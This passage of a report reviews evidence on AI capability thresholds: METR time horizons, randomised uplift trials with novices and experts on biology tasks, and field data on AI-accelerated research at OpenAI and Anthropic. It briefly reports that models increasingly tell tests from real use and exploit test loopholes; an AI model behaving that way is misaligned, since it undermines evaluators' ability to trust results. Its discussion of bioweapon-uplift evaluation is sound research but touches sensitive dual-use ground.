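In METR's curve, every doubling of human time represents the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for the systems and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

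The difficulty of a tenfold increase in the horizon therefore depends on the starting point. Nguyen and Fithian note that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. A threshold at 15 minutes would have given little warning before a model reached 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the best straight-line version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. They also see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising evenly on tasks longer than those METR has now.

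Nguyen and Fithian's model also produces a general ability score for each system without converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. So METR's horizons may be a good measure of general ability at software work even where they are a poor guide to the length of task a system can do.

They found another sign that a task's length leaves out much of what makes it hard. If length captured everything, all of a system's attempts at the same task would have the same result in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%.

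### Other kinds of work

METR has applied its method to other fields by combining existing benchmarks with estimates of how long people need for the questions. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. In visual computer use, such as clicking through menus, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at interpreting the screen. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, or more than two years of progress at four months per doubling. In its January post, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Measured in human working time, uneven ability means that the same model has horizons ranging from minutes to hours.

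These comparisons are rough. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes a slope of 0.6 for them, the average from METR's software tasks. It also leaves a field out of the main analysis if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25, because human time then predicts success too weakly for a horizon to mean much. This rule is sensible, but it excludes the fields in which models differ most from people, so the remaining horizons understate how uneven the models are.

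Even within software, human effort does not always predict model success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it. Pay should reasonably indicate the hours a job takes, and METR's researcher writes that he still does not know why there is no correlation.

The largest study outside METR's fields found a relationship so weak that METR's rule would probably exclude it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech, tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what workers do. People with experience in the relevant job judged over 60,000 answers and reported how long the work would take. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

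The models succeeded 60% of the time. A tenfold increase in task length lowered that rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, and the fitted success rates for leading models fell from 67% on six-minute tasks to 44% on five-day tasks. Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of −0.27 per tenfold increase in task length, compared with −1.08 when they analysed METR's data. Their slope is equivalent to a drop of about 0.08 per doubling, a third of METR's cut-off.

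If the curve is steep, progress comes as what they call a "crashing wave", where models quickly go from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them, while a shallow curve produces a "rising tide", where performance improves at every length together. They found a rising tide. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, leading models' success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% to above 70%, with similar gains on shorter and longer tasks.

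A horizon is a misleading summary of results like these. If a model's success rate rises from 50% to 55% at every task length, its 50% horizon grows by about a quarter under METR's average slope, but more than fivefold under the slope from Mertens and colleagues. Their data imply that horizons double every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimates, even though success at any given length rises by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, so they prefer to report success rates. Where success falls this slowly with task length, a safety threshold at "eight-hour tasks" would mark no particular change in ability, because the model would already do many week-long tasks and still fail many ten-minute ones.

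The reason the two studies differ so much is unclear. Errors in the reported times would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the gap, which they consider implausible. They suggest instead that METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, are more deterministic, whereas theirs often have no single right answer. Subject matter alone cannot explain the difference, because the slope for computing and mathematical jobs in their data was also shallow, at −0.29.

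The format of the tasks may matter more. Mertens and colleagues put all the relevant information into the prompt and asked for answers of at most 700 words. A person may need two days to write a report because they spend most of that time finding the information, so a model that receives it at the start has a much shorter job. The researchers also used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which AI seemed unlikely to save at least 10% of the time. The results are good evidence about self-contained writing and analysis, but provide little evidence about whether a model can work for days without losing track of a project, which is closer to what thresholds for autonomous AI are meant to capture.

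### Near the end of the scale

METR's tasks are becoming too easy for the best models. To estimate a model's time horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it has few left. METR estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's March note shows how much the central estimate depends on reasonable choices in the analysis.

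| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Without the publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 20 min |

The public tasks raise the result mostly because Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on a few machine learning problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems, and METR believes the scores are legitimate. The adjustment for errors in human times is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. But in every row, the model completes at least half of the tasks that take people five hours, so Anthropic could no longer have used its old checkpoint to rule anything out.

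In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, that was the last model on the chart. A developer with a 40-hour threshold could not use these tasks to show that its model was below that threshold.

METR has also proposed a scale in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI system achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The horizons of six AI models ranged from zero to $3,300. This scale doesn't divide results into success and failure, but it still needs a human baseline. METR based its baseline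 on an AI model's estimates and interviews with two contributors.

### Critics and METR's replies

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people. METR concedes much of this, acknowledging that its tasks are scored automatically, rarely penalize a single mistake and involve no cooperation with others. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but that performance was improving at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

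METR's researcher replies that errors in the human times would not change the doubling time much, even if they vary with task length, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. He considers the long-term trend the important result and does not claim to know any model's exact horizon. This is a good defence of METR's chart as evidence that AI is improving quickly. It is a weaker defence of using the chart to set a safety threshold, which depends on one model's horizon at one time.

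Another common complaint is that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, writes that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability, the main weakness of generative AI. METR agrees that a given time horizon does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, since some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. On the curve worked out above, the 98% horizon of Opus 4.5 would be about 22 seconds, though METR's data cannot support an estimate that far along the curve. Marcus's objection applies well to thresholds about replacing staff but is weaker for misuse, because an attacker who can recognise a success and tolerate the failures may be content with a rate far below 50%.

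Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that horizons on everyday work are much shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's scale with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. At 80% success, Naam puts the horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons on METR's scale would be 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, but these longer figures are extrapolated from a general index of AI capabilities because METR had not measured the models.

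Much of the gap may arise because the two scales measure different people's working time. The companies' researchers know their own code, and METR's contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as people familiar with the code. Dividing OpenAI's factor of 33 by those numbers leaves a factor of about 2 to 7, which messier work or an unreliable extrapolation could explain. The shorter horizons are more relevant to a threshold about replacing a company's researchers, because they come from those researchers' work. METR's contractors are a better comparison for someone who uses a model to attack unfamiliar software.

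## Controlled trials: what people achieve with AI, and how they compare with experts

A time horizon describes a model working alone. The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial like the one proposed earlier for clock repair. Random assignment lets a large enough trial rule out other explanations for a difference between the groups, such as more capable people being more likely to use AI.

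### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports the controlled trial that made the term "jagged frontier" popular. It studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) dates the working paper to September 2023 and its journal publication to March 2026, so the results are well known but concern an old model.

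About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks that ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without AI. Graders scored their answers 5.7 to 5.9 out of ten on average, compared with 4.4 for the group without AI. People who had done worse on a preliminary task gained the most.

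The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interview notes included details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed and tested the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% gave the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the introduction. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. The AI users finished sooner, and their recommendations scored higher for coherence even though more of them were wrong.

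The researchers chose this case to be beyond GPT-4's ability, so it shows that such tasks exist in ordinary professional work but not how common they are. It also shows that uplift can be negative. An evaluator who had used only the shoe tasks would have reported a large gain, even though the same model made consultants worse at the brand case.

### Novices with AI on written biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) tested whether AI can raise novices to expert scores. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on eight sets of difficult tasks, either with web access alone or with the web and several leading models of early 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

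The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). If novices without AI are right 5% of the time, the calculation is:

4.16 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.22

0.22 / (1 + 0.22) ≈ 18%

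In the paper's adjusted figures, accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. Accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high, which is still a large effect.

Expert scores were available for four of the task sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. On a related test about human pathogens, the same three groups scored 41.3%, 31.0% and 10.4%, respectively. Experts did better on a test of molecular biology methods, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with AI.

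The lead of novices with AI over experts is much less certain than their lead over unaided novices. On these three tests, novices had up to 90 minutes per question, whereas experts had 15 to 30. Extra time cannot explain the lead over unaided novices, who also had 90 minutes, but virologists might have done better with three to six times as long. The lead over experts on the virology test is also based on 60 questions, with two participants assigned to each. Even 120 attempts with AI would leave a margin of error of about 8 points, which is larger than the 5.5-point lead.

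Only ten people, most of them with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, took the tests that had expert scores. Zhang, Knight and colleagues had each of them alternate between tasks with AI and tasks without it, rather than randomising them. Because the same people produced both sets of results, differences in ability affect the comparison less. But what someone learns from a model on one task may help on the next task without it, which would make the uplift look smaller. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did the coding tasks and a long virology exercise, usually one task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

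Models working alone often beat novices who had access to them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. These novices often could not tell when the model was right, so they could not divide the work as well as the beginner and the model in the clock repair described earlier. That pair did well because whoever was better at a step did that step. Novices who deferred to the model more tended to score higher. When novices with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

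Assisted novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model. However, a few participants had found questions from the exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early, so the result is weak evidence that people improve on a model's answers.

The average novice's score in a controlled trial is a poor basis for a safety threshold because it can understate the most a novice could achieve with AI. On written tasks, a novice who copied the model's answers would often beat that average, so evaluators should report the model's own score next to the trial result.

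AI generally improved novices' performance, but not on the long virology exercise, where they scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Chance could explain the difference. The researchers had given every participant the main scientific paper on the subject, so the people without AI already had much of what a model could have found. The researchers had also left a required instruction out of the participants' version of the exercise.

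### Novices in a physical laboratory

Testing whether people can do laboratory work is harder than testing whether they can answer questions about it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of practical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus, with safety training and a description of each goal, but no protocols and no help from staff.

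The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The judges did not know which group each sample came from. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
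| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, from a model that pools all five | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The percentages in the first row represent five people and four people. The interval next to them runs from a reduction of about three quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times, so the main result is weak evidence about whether AI helped. The benefit was clearest in growing cells, though the difference was statistically significant only among the regular attenders. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

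After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, the AI group had the higher share of people who reached the step. Both analyses are weaker evidence than a planned main outcome, because the researchers had more freedom in choosing how to do them. But they agree, and they suggest that AI helped people start the tasks and get further in them, even if it rarely helped them finish.

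The trial was too small because the work was harder than anyone had expected. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Biology experts and people with a strong record in forecasting had predicted 12% and 27%. When few people succeed, even a large relative improvement is hard to detect. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly this many people:

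n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 250 participants in each of its two groups. The two groups together would have more than three times as many participants as this trial, and would take about 78,000 hours of their time.

### Why the two results can both be right

The low completion rate explains why the laboratory trial could have missed a real effect, but it probably does not explain the whole gap between the studies. The interval for the written tasks, converted from odds to accuracy, runs from about 2.4 to 5.3 times the unaided rate, while the pooled interval for the laboratory ends at 2.62. These intervals barely overlap, so AI probably did help less in the laboratory.

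One reason is that the groups without AI started from very different positions. SecureBio had removed from the virology test questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, so novices with only the web unsurprisingly did badly. In the laboratory, the internet group had 156 hours to search, watch demonstrations and try again. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

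Suppose beginners have to find the right method for repairing a clock and then carry it out by hand. After weeks of searching, 80% of those without AI find the method, compared with 99% of those with it. In both groups, 7% of those who know the method can carry it out, so the overall success rates are 5.6% and 6.9%. That difference is too small for a trial of 153 people to detect. Yet if the authority gave the same beginners an hour to answer a difficult written question about the method, AI might raise their accuracy from 5% to 18%.

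The laboratory participants also found it harder to get useful answers. Experts write benchmark questions, so the questions already describe the problem precisely and in the right technical terms. A beginner in the laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it. Although models can interpret photographs, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users, so using the model more does not seem to have solved the problem. Some of the difficulty came from the models, which often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing DNA sequences.

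Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to find it less helpful.

The written study is therefore better evidence about threats where knowledge is the main obstacle, and the laboratory trial is better evidence about threats where the main obstacle is practical work. Neither measures what today's models can do, because both used models from 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model.

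### Developers' own tests and the case of experts

Eight months before the laboratory trial appeared, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI developers for Epoch AI. They found no published information about such tests from four of them. The other four relied heavily on public benchmarks, and models already scored close to the maximum on most of these. The companies often described their remaining tests too briefly for outsiders to know what the tests measured.

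Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at a fivefold uplift, but people with only the internet scored 25%. The largest possible uplift on a test is the maximum score divided by the score without AI. If the maximum was 100%, the largest possible uplift here was fourfold, and no model could have reached the threshold. Anthropic did not publish the scoring range, so readers could not check whether the threshold could be reached.

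Ho and Berg also considered why sceptics doubt that AI can help amateurs make weapons. Text-based tests do not measure manual skill, and they barely address the difficulty of getting access to a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs, but made the risk plausible enough to justify Anthropic's ASL-3 protections.

They expected that laboratory trials might not settle the matter either. A trial can exaggerate the danger if the task is too simple or the laboratory comes equipped, and understate it if the trial is too short or the participants are less determined than a real attacker. The trial by Hong and colleagues had features of both kinds. It provided a working laboratory and materials, but its participants were paid volunteers who came for four hours a day.

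Experts may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. OpenAI tested this in early 2024 on 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, using GPT-4. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of the students' answers by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. But among the consultants, the weaker performers gained the most, so who gains more may depend on the task.

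Newer models have produced clearer results. Anthropic reported in 2025 that PhD-level experts with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as experts with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 out of 1, significantly higher than the 0.37 averaged by those with only the internet. Graders judged none of the plans fully workable. The lower ratio in the 2026 trial, about 1.7, does not show that the newer model helped less, because the tasks may have differed and a baseline of 0.37 limited the ratio to at most 2.7.

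Anthropic has also compared specialists in plant diseases with general microbiologists. According to *The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026), it recruited six biologists with PhDs, some from each group, for a task about defending crops against disease. Each worked for up to 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5 and a partner skilled at using language models. Two of the generalist teams reportedly scored higher. This design is relevant to Anthropic's upper weapons threshold because it tests whether a team with a model still needs a specialist. But six teams are far too few to answer that, and because no group worked without AI, the experiment cannot show how much of any team's success came from the model.

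These are all written tasks. No published laboratory trial appears to have compared experts' work with and without AI. This gap is serious if experts are the first people AI could make dangerous.

A commenter on the forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* compared the importance of novices and experts by supposing that one person in a million would want to kill millions of people. That rate gives 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with PhDs. The post's author replied that help to experts matters as an early warning. On the commenter's numbers, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose equal danger. That is possible if novices have almost no chance, as seems likely for a project in which most of them fail at an early step.

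### Counting successes or watching people work

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) doubt that statistical tests are the right goal for this kind of study. They asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common, safe procedure with bacteria. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Specialists helped participants who got stuck, including those without AI.

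After this pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that people vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They prefer to collect detailed observations of how AI helps and where it fails. In an earlier version of their study, for example, ChatGPT with video input kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Five participants are enough to reveal a fault like that, which a benchmark of written questions would probably miss.

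A developer still has to decide whether the help is large enough to require new safeguards, and needs more than descriptions to do so. Another of their recommendations would help more, which is to divide the work into segments and let people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. A trial can then produce useful numbers even when hardly anyone completes the whole project. Hong and colleagues partly achieved this by recording 22 steps, but participants had to succeed at some tasks before they could start others.

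*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) relies more on statistics, adapting standards from medicine, psychology and other fields into 33 guidelines. It recommends, for example, checking whether people in the group without AI are secretly using it. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 participants in the internet group admitted to doing so. It also recommends keeping the model version fixed. Hong and colleagues instead added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out during the trial, which is closer to real use but makes it harder to say which model the result describes.

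The guidelines require p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, instead of the usual 0.05. Under this rule, a trial would need about 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes a trial of a given size more likely to miss a real danger. The guidelines partly allow for this through effect sizes with confidence intervals and a scale that grades evidence from "suggestive" to "very strong" instead of only as significant or not.

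They also offer a template for claims, which must name the people, the AI access, the outcome, the comparison and the period. For the laboratory trial, the claim would be that eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models changed novices' completion of the core tasks by a factor of 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62) compared with the internet alone. "LLMs didn't help novices build viruses" is a much stronger claim, because it treats a failure to detect an effect as evidence that there was none.

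### Matching the trial to the threshold

The same guidelines note that many thresholds do not specify whether the people a model is compared with are allowed to use AI. The answer determines which groups a trial needs.

| Comparison | Example | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with and without AI, on written tasks | Zhang, Knight and colleagues | Help with knowledge and planning | Whether novices can do the physical work |
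| Novices with and without AI, in a laboratory | Hong and colleagues | Help with practical work | Whether novices reach expert level, because no experts took part |
| Novices with AI and experts without it | Zhang, Knight and colleagues | Whether AI raises novices to the level of unaided experts | The effect of giving both groups equal time |
| Experts with and without AI | Anthropic's 2026 trial | Help to skilled teams | Whether the model could replace a member of the team |
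| Generalists and specialists, both with AI | *The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* | Whether a team with AI still needs a specialist | How much the model contributed |

A model can meet a threshold for uplift without meeting one for expert-level performance, or the reverse. Suppose clockmakers complete 33% of repairs. A model that raises beginners' success rate from 1% to 10% gives them a tenfold uplift but leaves them far below the clockmakers. Another model that raises better-prepared beginners from 25% to 33% brings them to the clockmakers' level with an uplift of only 1.3 times. An authority that cares about the number of successful repairs should look at the absolute increase, which is nine percentage points in the first case and eight in the second.

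A developer can rule out a threshold only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below it. For the laboratory trial's pooled estimate, the upper end is 2.62. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not triple novices' success on a typical task of this kind, but it does not rule out a doubling.

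## Field observation: what systems at a given human-indexed level did in practice

Trials and benchmarks test systems in situations that researchers designed. The evaluation gap is the difference between how a system performs in these tests and what it does in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers now publish some figures on what their systems do at work, so outsiders can begin to compare how a system behaves with the human terms developers use to describe it.

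### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Between January and July, OpenAI's agents became more successful at the tasks its researchers gave them. But over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so tasks that would take a person a few days probably needed even more steering.

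These figures are consistent with OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction. They don't show that the system is worse than a human intern, because OpenAI gives no comparable figure for interns, and a supervisor may well step in at least once on most day-long tasks that an intern completes. The success rates are also uncertain, because an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes.

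The word "intern" also suggests things the definition doesn't cover. An intern does one person's work, whereas by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. An intern who handles three-day tasks well in June can often run a small project by August, but an AI system's success at well-defined tasks is much weaker evidence that it could do research without direction.

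### Six days on an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had, for each question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

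The agents did all the engineering the research required. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and the only technical obstacle they could not overcome was a bug in the software that ran the agents. But the researchers gave the agents' two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind could. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

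AI-written reviews of the drafts had listed many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A person who knew why a paper was weak and still had money to improve it would normally run a better experiment.

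Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Despite their expertise, the collaborators underestimated the agents' engineering ability. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

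Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways. But nobody gave a junior researcher the same six days, and the original papers took months. The study shows that the agents fell below the standard of a good conference paper, but many human interns would also fall below it in six days.

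### Faster research without a replacement researcher

Anthropic describes its progress with a graded scale from Epoch AI instead of a job title. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It had not reached AL5 in any of the work measured.

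Judging by these figures, Anthropic's research still seems to depend mostly on people. In August, the company did not yet believe that AI was making its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings in November. The main result was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's own range for the acceleration was wider, from 1.3 to 3, and METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

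The work that Claude leads probably can't explain so large an effect. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of:

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

METR's central estimates imply that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The comparison is rough, because one figure measures shares of work and the other measures benchmark scores, and Claude's share may have grown since August. But it suggests that much of the gain came from work in which Claude only assisted. METR's interviews support this, since staff said research advanced mainly with AI help rather than through fully autonomous contributions.

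Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using its best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company. Even accurate answers would be compatible with METR's estimate. If people did half of a project 12 times as fast and the other half at their usual speed, they would finish the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

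These findings show a risk in thresholds based on AI replacing researchers. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from automated research and concluded that the assessment did not adequately support its own conclusion, in part because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. Six months later, METR found roughly this kind of acceleration, which a developer watching only for the moment when AI could replace a researcher would have missed.

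Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration has probably been crossed, though Anthropic has not yet published its own assessment. METR cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which matters because the policy's current wording requires twice the best earlier rate.

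The rejected papers and the faster progress are easier to reconcile if much AI development consists of engineering and improving scores on well-specified measures. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of that development depends on open-ended research. METR's benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could also exaggerate the real improvement.

### AI reviewers and student reviewers

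Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether their AI reviewers recognised bad papers or would have rejected any paper. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) used better material for studying AI reviewing. It drew on 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan, in which students fitted models to data on subjects such as epidemics. About five students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked their points and added others. Four AI agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions, then reviewed the same projects.

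On average, the agents found between 32% and 36% of the weaknesses on the human lists. All four agents missed 271 of the human points. More than half of these concerned the interpretation of results or the quality of the argument, such as whether a conclusion followed from the evidence.

The agents also found serious errors that the human reviewers had missed. In one epidemic model, the code used the number of people currently infected to calculate how many lost their immunity, when it should have used the number who had recovered. All four agents noticed this, but none of the human reviewers did. The agents read and ran the code, which human reviewers typically don't do.

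The overlap of about a third looks like a poor result for the agents, but a single student might have done no better. The human list combines the work of about five students. If each student independently finds any given weakness with probability p, the average share of the combined list that one student found is:

p / (1 − (1 − p)⁵)

With p = 0.2, this is about 30%. The true share could be higher or lower, and nobody outside the course can calculate it because the individual reviews are not public. The study therefore shows that people and AI found different problems, but not that the AI was a worse reviewer than one graduate student.

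Lee and colleagues' results also don't show how often the agents raised false alarms. The agent without special instructions reported six or seven major problems per project that no human had raised, and the researchers checked only selected cases by hand. AI agents also matched the problems raised by the agents with those raised by humans. The researchers then scored each match, judging 75% clearly correct, 7.4% incorrect and the rest open to dispute.

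Better instructions changed what the agents noticed without clearly increasing their overlap with people. An agent with a checklist and course notes pointed out missing comparisons with simpler models in about 13 of the 16 projects from one semester, while the agent without them did so in none. But only the agent without special instructions noticed that one project had never rebuilt its model after changing it, so the project had almost certainly compared the old model with itself. An evaluator who adds a checklist to get the best from a model may lose some of its other abilities.

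The weaknesses may also be specific to this set-up. Lee and colleagues' agents often missed conclusions that went beyond the evidence, but the AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues objected to one. Finding out whether AI could check the work of AI researchers would require testing the particular reviewer on the particular kind of error.

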